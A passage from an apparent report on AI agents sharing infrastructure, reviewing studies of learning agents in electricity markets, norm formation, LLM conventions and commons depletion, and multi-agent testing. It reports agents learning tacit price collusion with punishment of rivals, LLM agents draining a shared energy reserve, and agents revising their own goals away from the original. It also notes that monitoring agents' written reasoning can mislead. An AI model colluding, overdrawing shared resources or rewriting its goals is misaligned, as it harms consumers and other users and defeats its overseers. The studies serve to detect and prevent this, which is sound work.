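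The city now builds a connecting road, so short that it takes no time, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. At first, a driver who takes both narrow roads needs 30 + 30 = 60 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone does this, each narrow road takes 60 minutes and the trip takes 120. Returning to an old route wouldn't help, because it also takes 60 + 60 minutes. Closing the new road would save every driver 30 minutes.

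Roughgarden shows that this effect, known as *Braess's paradox*, can be far more severe in large networks where delays rise more steeply with traffic. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can detect it in every network. An operator that adds capacity should therefore simulate how agents will respond, and keep the option to close the new link or charge for its use.

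Power grids have a physical version of the paradox, in which no agent chooses a route because current divides among the lines according to their electrical properties. Upgrading one line sends extra current around a loop, which raises the load on any line where it flows in the same direction as the existing current. *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids* (Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a laboratory grid with two generators and two motors, where upgrading one line relieved its neighbour but increased the current on a line farther away. In a simulation of planned extensions to the German grid, a new direct-current link from Emden to the Ruhr area drew so much power that it overloaded an existing line into Emden. Upgrading the existing line first would prevent the overload.

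### Electricity prices at each location

Many electricity markets charge for scarce line capacity through *locational prices*. The price at a location is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there. Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing*, a university course page, works through an example with two locations:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 MWh | 800 MWh |
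| Local generator's cost | $20 per MWh | $40 per MWh |
| Output if the line has no limit | 900 MWh | 0 MWh |
| Output if the line can carry 500 MWh | 600 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Price with the limit | $20 | $40 |

Without a limit, the cheap generator supplies everyone and the price is $20 at both locations. With the limit, the cheap generator can send only 500 MWh to location 2, and the expensive generator has to supply the other 300. Any additional MWh at location 2 would have to come from the expensive generator, so the price there is $40.

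Customers pay $34,000 in total and the generators receive $24,000. The remaining $10,000 is the $20 price difference times the 500 MWh on the line, much like toll revenue. The price also gives useful incentives to agents that have no information about the line. A battery at location 2 earns $40 for each MWh it supplies, and each MWh reduces the need for power from elsewhere.

With a single price of $20 that doesn't account for the line, the second generator would lose $20 on each MWh, and the operator would have to pay it an extra $6,000 to run. *Price Distortions in Korea's Electricity Market* (2026) attributes significant side payments in a single-price system to this mismatch between prices and the production plan.

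The line limit also gives the second generator *market power*, the ability to raise the price by itself. Location 2 cannot get its last 300 MWh from anyone else, so the generator could ask for $100 instead of $40. Tacit collusion, by contrast, depends on how rivals would react if one of them lowered its price, and learning agents might arrive at it without being told to.

### Learning to bid in a seven-bus market

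*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tests this possibility in a simulated market with seven connection points, called *buses*, and four generators controlled by learning agents. The generators can produce 157 MW together, and total demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW. If any one generator withdrew, the other three could still meet even the highest demand, provided the lines could carry the power.

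Each round works like this:

1. Every agent submits a bid curve, which starts at its generator's true cost and rises with output. The agent chooses only how steeply.
2. The operator calculates the cheapest production plan that respects the line limits, and pays each generator its local price.
3. Each agent observes its own output, its own profit and the price at every bus. It does not observe its rivals' bids or profits.

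The agents also keep a limited history of their own bids and observations. They have no description of the network or the market's rules. They learn over 100,000 rounds by trial and error, with profit as the reward (*reinforcement learning*).

Nobody tells the agents to collude, and they do not communicate when they bid. But during training, the software that evaluates each agent's bids may use joint market information that real rivals would not share. The study therefore supports the claim that collusive strategies exist in such a market more strongly than the claim that separately trained agents would find them.

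Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained agents in 18 versions of the market. They varied demand and the differences between the generators' costs, and ran each combination with and without line limits. They calculated the *markup*, the percentage by which the average price exceeded what it would have been if every generator had bid its true cost. They plot the price markups but give no percentages for prices or profits. They describe the price markups as "generally modest" without line limits and "substantially higher" with them. With line limits, markups increased with demand and were larger when the generators' costs were similar.

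High markups could come from market power alone, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three further tests:

- *Punishment.* They forced one agent to bid for the highest immediate profit. Under collusion, its rivals should lower their bids for a while, reduce its profit, and then return to their old bids.
- *Short-sightedness.* They retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on future profit. This should make collusion harder to learn, so bids should fall.
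- *Short-term temptation.* They let the agents take turns choosing the bid with the highest immediate profit. Under collusion, the first agents to deviate should gain initially but end up with less than before.

They tested only the three markets that looked most informative, where prices were fairly stable, agents did not simply bid at the upper limit, and an agent was passing up some immediate profit.

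| Market, all with line limits | Punishment | Short-sightedness | Short-term temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Rivals punish, then forgive | Punishment disappears | Gain, then loss |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals punish | Punishment disappears | Gain, then loss |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | None | No punishment before or after | Pattern absent |

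Seredyński and Tsaousoglou judge the two low-demand markets consistent with tacit collusion and attribute the high prices in the third to market power. They selected these markets because they looked suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be.

The second test is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Short-sighted agents were expected to bid lower, but their bids did not fall systematically in any of the three markets. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count the test as passed in the low-demand markets because the punishment disappeared. They accept that the grid's structure helps keep prices high. It may be the main reason, since agents that did not punish one another bid about as steeply.

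The disappearance has two possible explanations, because agents with little memory may be unable to respond to a rival's earlier bid at all, whether to punish the rival or just to compete. Restoring the agents' memory while keeping them short-sighted would help to separate the two.

### High prices that nobody enforces

Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that prices alone cannot reveal collusion, because a cartel holds only if its members punish anyone who cheats. Rivals may also charge high prices out of habit or because they misread the market.

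The audit copies a running simulated market together with its agents. In one copy, it forces an agent to cut its price for one round, and it leaves the other copy undisturbed. Both copies use the same random numbers, so almost any later difference between them results from the cut. For example, suppose two sellers each charge 1.81 and the audit forces one down to 1.63. If the other seller then charges 1.63 in that copy but still charges 1.81 in the undisturbed one, it has fully matched the cut.

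Competing sellers normally respond to a rival's price cut to some extent. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, a seller that only maximises its current profit lowers its price by 29–44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is stronger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the rival. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's punishment test has no baseline for normal competitive responses.

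Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as sellers. Some trained against a rival that always copied the seller's last price. These sellers learned to keep prices high, and when two identical ones then competed, they earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so a seller could increase its profit by cutting its price. This happened in all three training runs.

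Other copies learned to match price cuts by training against a rival that often undercut them. In the first run, two such sellers earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, almost the same as the other pair, but each matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money. The result was fragile, because only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced high prices in this way, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable even when a rival matched them.

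Customers pay the same high price whether or not the agents enforce it, but the remedies differ. If nobody enforces the price, one owner with better software can undercut the others and keep the gain, but that owner has little reason to try if the other agents match every cut.

Tran and Yu also found that two easier kinds of evidence, price patterns and agents' written reasoning, can mislead. One model that pursued only current profit still raised and lowered its price with its rival's previous price, a pattern that an earlier study had treated as a sign of punishment. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. A monitor that reads agents' written reasoning could therefore raise false alarms.

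### Rivals that share bidding software

Rivals may not need to punish one another if the same company's software bids for all of them. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines this in Australia's national electricity market, where battery operators bid for every five-minute interval. Among the batteries whose software Eschenbaum could identify, two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the capacity.

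He found that batteries with the same software bid alike. This doesn't prove collusion, because software that uses one forecast for all its customers will produce similar bids even if it bids in each owner's interest. So he recalculated the market outcome as if a battery had offered more power at the going price.

Suppose the extra sales would have earned the battery's owner $200, but the lower price would have cost another owner's battery $250. An owner concerned only with its own profit would have sold. If the software gives the other owner's loss a weight λ, holding back makes sense only if 200 − 250λ is zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.8. A weight of 0 means the software serves only the battery's owner, and 1 means it treats the two batteries as one business.

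Eschenbaum estimated a weight close to 1 in the evening peak, but only where one provider's software controlled roughly 30–70% of the battery capacity near the market price. Below 30% he found no such restraint, and above 70% he had too few cases with several owners to tell. He estimates that this costs consumers about $5.5 million a year.

He also replaced the batteries that shared software with 500 comparable groups that did not, and none explained the restraint as well. Costs missing from the data could still explain part of it. For Fluence at shares of 30–40%, a hidden cost of $8 per MWh would be enough, which is below his $11 benchmark, though most of the other cases would need more. The study describes the batteries' behaviour but does not show how the software produced it or whether anyone intended it.

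### What a market monitor can measure

No single measurement identifies collusion, because each has an innocent explanation:

| Measurement | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Markup over estimated costs | Prices above the competitive level | Market power from line limits, or wrong cost estimates |
| Correlation between rivals' bids | Coordination | Shared forecasts, weather or software |
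| Immediate profit that an agent leaves unused | Deliberate restraint | Poor software, or costs missing from the data |
| One software provider's share of capacity near the market price | A risk that rivals bid as one | A large share is not misconduct |
| Rivals' response to a forced price cut | Enforcement | Ordinary competition, if the response is weak |

The third measurement compares an agent's profit with what it could earn from its best possible bid if its rivals' bids stayed the same. An agent that earns €100 but could earn €130 could increase its profit by 30%. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used this figure, along with the markup and the correlations, to choose their three markets, and a monitor could use the same measurements to decide where to investigate.

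A battery's costs are hard to estimate because selling now means giving up a later sale. Eschenbaum had to model the value of stored energy before he could judge whether a battery was holding back. Ownership records are easier to obtain, but they would not have revealed the problem he found. They list the batteries as independent competitors, yet 83% of the benefit from one battery's restraint went to batteries with a different owner.

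The forced price cut gives the most direct evidence but requires copies of the agents. If a monitor cannot copy them, Tran and Yu suggest testing them in a replica of the market or comparing the effects of cuts across similar markets, though the results are less precise.

### Changing the market

A cap on bids limits how much any agent can ask for, but it does not always cap the price. *Summer Tutorial* (Hedman, 2025) gives an example with three locations in which generators bid $50 and $100. When demand at one location rises from 5 to 6 MW, the price there jumps from $25 to $125. To deliver the extra megawatt without overloading a line, the operator has to cut the $50 generator by 0.5 MW and raise the $100 generator by 1.5 MW, which adds $150 − $25 = $125 to the total cost. A $100 bid cap would not prevent this. A cap low enough to limit market power may also prevent generators from recovering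 their costs.

*More line capacity* lets distant generators compete, and markups in the seven-bus market were much smaller without line limits. But lines are expensive, and they can increase the load on other lines or raise a local price. In another of Hedman's examples, increasing the capacity of two lines cuts the total cost of supply from $11,500 to $10,300 but raises the price at one location from $50 to $85 without lowering it anywhere else.

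Publishing less data makes it harder for agents to notice when a rival stops colluding, but it also withholds information that helps them use the infrastructure well. In July 2025, Australia began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Batteries with the same software then bid even more alike, but all batteries also became better at saving energy for when it was scarce.

*Limiting a software provider's share* would address the behaviour that Eschenbaum found. His threshold of about 30% comes from one market and two providers, so another market might need a different limit. Owners might also have to give up the best software, and agents from different providers could still learn to collude.

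*Restricting agents' memory* removed the punishment in the seven-bus market but did not reliably lower the bids. An agent without memory may also be worse at planning when to charge a battery.

*Testing agents before admission* could reveal whether they enforce high prices. Tran and Yu used the same training method in nine runs, and only some produced agents that enforced high prices, so the monitor would have to test the trained agent itself. It would also have to test the agent with likely rivals, including copies of itself, and repeat the test as the agent learns. Providers may object to handing over their software.

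### Why a price cannot protect a power line

In the two-location example, the operator's production plan kept the line within the 500 MWh limit that engineers had set, and the prices followed from that plan. The prices did not themselves enforce the limit, because at $20, which equals its cost, the first generator would earn the same profit by producing 900 MWh as by producing 600. Producing 900 would put 800 MWh on the line.

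A toll has the same weakness. It influences how many drivers choose a road, but anyone willing to pay can still enter. That is acceptable when the harm is a few minutes' delay, but not when one more lorry would overload a bridge.

Prices can also adjust too slowly or change too abruptly. A five-minute market could not have responded in time to the data centres in Virginia that disconnected from the grid within seconds, and real-time prices can trigger the oscillations described earlier. In Hedman's first example, an agent that started charging a battery because power cost $25 could push the price to $125 by drawing one extra megawatt.

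A price also reflects only the limits that the operator includes in its calculation. If the calculation omits a voltage limit, the cheapest plan may violate that limit while every price looks normal. The operator therefore needs to enforce physical limits regardless of price, through connection rules and protection equipment, and use prices only to allocate the capacity within those limits.

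## Letting agents negotiate and change their rules

Safety limits, arbiters and prices all need somebody to design a rule and apply it to every agent. Li and colleagues doubt that this can work once many organisations run learning agents on the same infrastructure. They propose that agents develop and revise their own *norms*, or rules of conduct, by reacting to one another.

### The argument for changeable norms

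Li and colleagues start from four weaknesses that they see in game theory and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn together:

- Each agent has a fixed objective, although priorities can change after deployment.
- The designer decides in advance how the agents relate, although the same two agents may need to compete at one time and cooperate at another.
- The designer also chooses the method of coordination in advance, which is impractical when separate companies build the agents.
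- The cost of coordinating agents grows exponentially with their number.

They conclude that agents should be able to adjust their objectives, compromise and form coalitions in response to feedback. They expect that more capable agents will still need shared norms, because agents that each optimise alone may compete for resources and miss mutually beneficial deals.

These premises do not fully support the conclusion. A fixed rule can respond to changing conditions, as a marginal-cost toll does when it falls to zero on an empty road. Rivals can also agree on a method of coordination in advance, as the drone companies near Dallas did. Changeable norms also have a scaling problem, since 1,000 agents have 999,000 one-way relationships to track. The narrower claim that still holds is that agents will meet situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and they need some way to handle them.

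### A penalty for hoarding

In the framework, an agent has a goal, a policy for acting and communicating, a learning algorithm, experience and relationships. The world consists of environments, each with its own states, possible actions, dynamics and rewards. Norms consist of the network of relationships, agents' impacts, their expectations of one another, and *protocols*, which are the rules themselves. If a car expects others to merge smoothly but one forces it to brake, the mismatch is feedback that can change a protocol or a relationship.

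A protocol can forbid an action or change what an agent aims for. Li and colleagues give an example of the second kind, which discourages hoarding:

adjusted objective = original objective − α × H

Here H measures how much the agent hoards and α sets the size of the penalty. Take the two depots from the start of this report, which charge their vans behind one transformer, and let H be 1 for drawing full power and 0 for pacing. Each agent then compares these scores:

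| Choice | Other depot paces | Other depot draws full power |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 30 | 10 |
| Full power, no penalty | 40 | 20 |
| Full power, α = 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Full power, α = 15 | 25 | 5 |

Full power adds 10 vans whatever the other depot does, so the penalty changes the choice only if α is above 10. If α is 15, both agents pace and each depot has 30 vans ready. If α is 5, both still draw full power and each depot has 20 ready.

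However, the penalty exists only in the agents' calculations. If depot B's owner sets α back to 0 while depot A's agent keeps it at 15, B has 40 vans ready and A has 10. A's owner then has a reason to remove the penalty too. Letting the agents learn α does not help, because an agent that adjusts it to get more vans ready that night will lower it. The system operator could charge the owners real money for hoarding, but somebody would have to set and enforce that price.

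Li and colleagues accept that norms require sacrifices and suggest that "worker" agents might take lower rewards to support a "boss" agent. This arrangement may suit robots with one owner, but a delivery company has little reason to lose vans to benefit a rival.

### Trust and coalitions

Repeated dealings could give agents the missing incentive. In the framework, agent i keeps a number wᵢⱼ for the strength of its relationship with agent j, and updates it based on j's observed impact and i's own expectations. The strength can differ in each direction.

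Li and colleagues do not specify a formula for updating trust. Suppose depot A expects depot B to pace on 80% of nights, but B does so on only 30%. If A adjusts its trust in B by a fifth of the difference, trust falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If A then stops pacing, B has 20 vans ready each night instead of the 30 it would have if both paced, so cheating leaves B worse off in the long run.

This could work for two depots that share a transformer every night. But two robotaxis from large fleets may never meet again, so each would have to decide whether to trust the other based on its maker, and a software update could make past experience with that maker's cars irrelevant.

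A coalition may form when the strengths of the relationships inside it add up to at least a threshold θ. This favours large groups, because they have more links to add up. If θ is 2, two agents that trust each other at 0.6 fall short, because their two links (one in each direction) total 1.2. Three agents that trust one another at only 0.4 qualify, because their six links total 2.4. Using the average strength instead of the sum would avoid this.

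The framework also lets agents choose whom to contact in proportion to trust. An agent with trust of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 in three others would contact the first two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time and the third never, so a newcomer whose trust started at zero could not earn trust this way. Trust within a group also doesn't protect outsiders. Li and colleagues warn that energy agents could form a coalition and raise prices without a formal agreement.

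### An equation that assumes stability

To analyse whether norms settle, Li and colleagues write:

rate of change of P = −γ(P − P*)

P is the current protocol, P* is its resting point, and γ is the rate at which P moves toward P*. Suppose cars leave gaps of 30 metres, the resting point is 40 metres, and γ is 0.1 per day. The 10-metre difference halves about every seven days, so after a week the gaps are about 35 metres.

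The equation assumes the stability it is meant to analyse. If γ is positive and P* stays fixed, the protocol converges to P* from every starting point. In one special case, P* is the protocol that maximises the sum of all the agents' objectives. For the depots, that would mean pacing, but each depot gains by drawing full power, and the equation doesn't explain why they would move towards pacing instead. Li and colleagues add that protocols may never converge, but the equation allows this only if P* keeps moving or γ stops being positive.

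Delay can also remove the guarantee. If agents react to the norm as it was some time ago, the same equation produces growing swings once γ times the delay exceeds about 1.57. In the example, that happens with a delay of 16 days.

### Learning from minor collisions

Li and colleagues illustrate the framework with two hypothetical case studies, one on driving and one on energy. The energy case includes the charging chain described earlier. Neither case includes experiments, so they show what the framework is for but not whether it works.

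In the driving case, one car stops abruptly because it judges another to be aggressive. A third car expected the first to keep a steady speed, and a chain of collisions follows. If the cars could change their norms, they would experiment instead. Rewards might at first encourage them to drive more aggressively, and one car might test how closely it can follow another. In the authors' words, "a minor fender bender might teach a valuable lesson about boundaries."

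This is the weakest part of the proposal. A car cannot ensure that its experiment ends in a minor collision. In the earlier example of a safe following distance, a gap only 8 metres too short led to an impact at 29 km/h. The passengers of the car in front would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Serious crashes are also too rare on the road for cars to learn from them quickly. Simulation avoids the injuries, but its lessons apply on the road only if the simulated cars behave like the rivals that the car will meet.

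The framework allows protocols that forbid unsafe actions, which Li and colleagues consider particularly useful for self-driving cars. But they describe protocols as learnable and do not say which ones agents may never change. They acknowledge that an agent rewarded only for its own success might learn to drive boldly because others will yield.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Li and colleagues also worry about a more basic problem than traffic, which they call the dilemma of self-reference. An agent that revises its goal needs some standard for judging whether the new goal is better. That standard is itself a goal, so the agent either cannot revise it or needs a further standard to do so.

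Suppose a building controller starts with the goal of keeping residents warm at low cost. After many conflicts with the car charger, it changes its goal to avoiding conflicts and lets the flats get cold. This counts as an improvement under the new goal even though it fails the original one. If several agents revise their goals independently, coordination that worked before may break down.

Li and colleagues respond that goal revision needs an anchor, a stable framework for evaluating changes and keeping them within bounds. They do not specify the framework or say who would set it. If agents could rewrite the framework, the dilemma would return, so at least part of the framework has to come from outside the agents.

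### What the theorems rule out

Even agents with fixed goals may never settle into an equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied agents that continuously adjust their strategies using their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other agents' payoffs. Such adjustment is called *uncoupled*, and it is a natural description of agents with rival owners. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

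One version of the proof uses a game that can describe three radio transmitters sharing two channels. Transmitter A suffers interference from B, B from C, and C from A, so each does better on a different channel from the transmitter that interferes with it. No fixed assignment of channels avoids interference for all three. In the only equilibrium, each transmitter uses each channel half the time.

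1. If C values one channel slightly more than the other, the equilibrium changes, and A must use one channel, say, 51% of the time. A has no information about C's payoffs.
2. A rule that works in both versions must therefore let A rest at 50% in one and 51% in the other, even though B and C both stay at 50% and A's own payoffs are the same.
3. So A does not correct a small error in its own share. By the same argument, neither do B and C.
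4. For every small disturbance to die out, the three self-corrections would have to add up to a negative number. They add up to zero, so the equilibrium is not stable.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules still reach equilibrium in some families of games, including those that agents can solve by discarding inferior strategies one after another. The depots' game is one of these, so their agents can reliably reach its equilibrium, but that equilibrium is the bad one with 20 vans each. Uncoupled rules can also lead to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which agents follow a shared signal such as a traffic light and none gains by ignoring it.

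Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents can also reach an equilibrium in fixed strategies, if one exists, by experimenting at random and remembering only the last two periods. Random experiments are easier to accept in a market than at a junction.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on information. They describe a game with two players and three actions each in which no rule converges, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. Their theorem has its own conditions:

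- The rule is deterministic and continuous, and it never moves away from an equilibrium.
- Convergence means that some single measure keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.
- The game is *degenerate*, meaning that its payoffs coincide in a way that almost no games do. Its equilibria form a closed loop.

Milionis and colleagues show that a convergent rule exists for any non-degenerate game, which is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But this requires calculating the equilibrium first, and no efficient method for doing so is known. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjectured that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no rule can both converge in every game and be efficient to calculate at each step.

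Settling for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching strategies, does not always help. Milionis and colleagues found a broader set of games where no rule converges even to an approximate equilibrium, if the rule must stop at every one. An earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extends this numerically to approximate equilibria where players could gain up to about 0.09 by switching, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

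The theorems rule out only a guarantee for all games, so they do not show that any particular charging or traffic system will fail to settle. A vendor can still prove convergence for a defined class of games, and the operator can ask whether its infrastructure belongs to that class.

It should also consider how fast agents learn and how much total demand there is. Many learning rules converge in congestion games, where agents choose among routes that slow down as they fill. But according to *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021), a common rule with a fixed learning rate becomes unstable or chaotic on just two routes once total demand passes a threshold. The equilibrium can then be a poor guide to actual delays. In the two-route games of *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), the equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay, but the average delay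 while agents keep learning can be far higher.

These results support Li and colleagues' doubts about using equilibrium to predict what agents will do. The results also give no reason to expect agents that change their goals as well to settle more easily.

### Conventions among language models

Experimental results are more encouraging when agents only need to agree. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments with groups of 24 agents, all using the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

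Every group agreed on one letter, and groups using three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, an agent almost always repeated a choice that had just matched (99.4% of the time for one model) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). These habits were enough to spread a convention without a leader.

However, the groups' choice of convention was biased. Even when agents with no history were equally likely to pick either of two letters, Q and M, groups settled on M more often, so testing one agent without a history would have missed the bias. It appeared by the third interaction. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

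Group size can also affect which convention agents adopt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), every simulated population above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with 20 vehicles might therefore produce a different convention from a fleet of 2,000. Agreement isn't certain either. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has a separate category for word pairs on which populations fail to agree within 100,000 rounds.

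Agents sometimes appear to form a convention without learning from each other, because they already share a habit. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached agreement as early as the test could detect it. In the five with full records, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always by choosing the first name in the list. Ashery and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the list for each agent, but all the agents in a group still used the same model. Agents from rival makers may have different habits, like the two copies of GPT-3.5 that learned to pull over to opposite sides.

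A minority of agents that never adapt can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letter. In the 2026 benchmark, six such agents out of 24 did so within 162 interactions. On a road, a carmaker whose cars never adapt could set the convention for everyone else's, even if it is a bad one.

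The main limitation for shared infrastructure is that all the agents in these games gained equally from a match, as drivers do when they agree on which side of the road to use. Agents deciding which depot gets the power would not gain equally.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

Agents do worse when they compete for a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households or businesses that generate solar power by day and need electricity at night. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going, and could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, reduce its demand or draw from the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see one another's contributions and withdrawals.

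The reserve refilled like a fish population, fastest at a medium level and more slowly when it was low. The researchers kept demand constant and varied how fast the reserve refilled. Each run used four copies of one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drained the reserve too far. In the 20% case, early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The agents then had to rely more on backup energy, and the reserve lost capacity.

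Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents who valued each round's supply 5% less than the previous round's would have preserved the reserve, because each needed it later. The models behaved as if they gave the future much less weight than that, so selfishness alone does not explain their behavior. Better planning might therefore help here, unlike in the depots' game, where full power is the better choice every night.

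The refilling rule limits what the experiment shows about power grids, since being half full does not make a real battery charge faster. The agents were also small or mid-sized models with no way to bargain.

### Negotiating in natural language

Communication might prevent some of these failures, and language models let agents communicate without a special message format for every situation. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ordinary language as the main way for vehicles to communicate. A car could report in less than 100 bytes that it is slowing down because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady. Raw sensor data showing the cyclist would take megabytes and leave out the car's intention. People and cars with different sensors and software could all use the message.

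Gao and colleagues answer three objections:

- *Ambiguity.* "Nearby" is less precise than a coordinate. They reply that messages can include numbers, such as a plan to stop 10 metres before a junction, and that many warnings don't need them.
- *Delay.* Language models take time to run. They expect smaller, specialised models to become fast enough, and point out that some cars will run such models anyway.
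- *False messages.* Anyone who can write a sentence could try to mislead a car. They suggest checking the sender's authority, as a driver obeys a police officer but not a child, and leave the method to future research.

Checking a sender's identity would not ensure that its message is true. In one of their examples, a car asks for priority because of a medical emergency. A genuine Tesla or Waymo could send that message without an emergency, and the receiving car would have no way to check the claim.

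In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) prefer explicit protocols. Older agent languages define what counts as a request or a promise, while a language model infers the meaning statistically. In their example, a person who wants to avoid a visitor asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The agent should answer only if it already has the information, but it might ask the visitor and reveal who wants to know. On a road, "I'll let you through" could mean now or after the next car. The two positions can be combined, since Gao and colleagues accept that structured data may accompany the text.

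Agents that negotiate in language can still reach a standoff. In *CoLMIN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a junction where one car plans to turn left, another plans to go straight, and each expects the other to yield. If each car proposes only one plan per round, each may keep repeating its own. The researchers' system generates several joint plans each round, and an evaluator scores them. Negotiation ends when a plan scores high enough or the rounds run out. In a driving simulator, this raised the overall success rate by 13% in a difficult lane-changing scenario.

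The limit on rounds ensures that the talks end, but doesn't guarantee a good plan. The cars in *CoLMIN* also share one objective, their combined driving performance. Cars with conflicting objectives would first have to agree on the evaluator, because it determines how much each car's delay counts. The power-grid study described earlier gave language models conflicting objectives, but its agents had minutes or hours to bargain rather than seconds.

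Language is poorly suited to avoiding an imminent crash, because a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres during a two-second exchange. It suits a standoff much better. The Tesla and the Waymo that needed five minutes to pass each other in Austin had plenty of time to exchange messages. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), real use would still require a shared picture of the situation, synchronised timing, a reliable way to turn words into vehicle controls, and safety checks.

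### Adapting only inside fixed limits

One compromise is to let agents negotiate and learn, but only within limits they cannot change. Suppose the two depots share a 400-kilowatt transformer. Each may always draw 150 kilowatts, and their agents bargain over the remaining 100. If the talks fail, each depot stays at 150. Equipment at the transformer enforces the 400-kilowatt limit, so the agents cannot overload it even if they strike a bad bargain or never settle on a norm.

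In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested something similar with five language-model agents that share a simulated fishery. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs and adopted them by majority vote. A fixed checker rejected any law that changed forbidden quantities, created money or set catch limits too low to live on, and it rechecked the laws every round.

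When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. With 40 runs in each condition, the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The checker enforced its own fixed limits, but such limits protect only the quantities they cover, and none of them stopped the agents from overfishing.

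Rehm also found that the preview agents saw before voting missed a law's later effects, because it showed only what the law would do in the current state. A law that removed a named agent passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate, but 55% of the time when it would happen only in a later crisis. An operator that lets agents propose norms should therefore test each one under scarcity and equipment failure as well as in normal conditions.

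The compromise has drawbacks. If depot A closes for a holiday, depot B can still draw at most 250 kilowatts, and 150 kilowatts go unused unless the rules let A release its share. A car that may never cross a solid line cannot cross one even to let an ambulance through. Agents can also collude, make the same owner wait each time or stop altogether while staying within every limit. Their power use could also swing back and forth within the limits unless these include a ramp limit.

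The largest drawback of barring agents from changing their rules is that they cannot correct a bad limit. Germany's solar inverters all applied the 50.2 Hz rule even after it had become dangerous, and changing it took years. Agents free to revise the rule might have spread out their thresholds sooner, or they might have all moved to another shared threshold. Operators can reduce the delay by making limits adjustable remotely and by letting agents propose changes that people must approve before they take effect.

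## Testing mixed populations and monitoring them

An operator that tests agents one at a time learns little about how they will respond to one another. Most simulation tests of driving software put a single self-driving car among scripted cars, which follow a fixed path or a simple rule. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that such a test misses. A self-driving car avoids a scripted car, but when a second self-driving car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two collide. Each changes its path in response to the other, which the scripted car did not do.

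The tool EVITA searches for situations in which several cars make one another change plans. With Baidu's Apollo driving software, it found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types. An earlier tool found 30 collisions of 4 types, and generally used more cars.

### A sequence of tests

An operator can work up to the live system in five stages:

1. **Pairs in simulation.** Test every pair of products, and each product with a copy of itself. Vary the speeds, the layout and which agent arrives first.
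2. **Larger mixed populations.** Add agents up to the density expected in operation, and vary each product's share. In the earlier price loop, two agents have a loop gain of only 0.1 and would pass any pair test, but 20 agents reach the limit of 1.
3. **Unfamiliar partners.** Add agents that the developer has never tested against.
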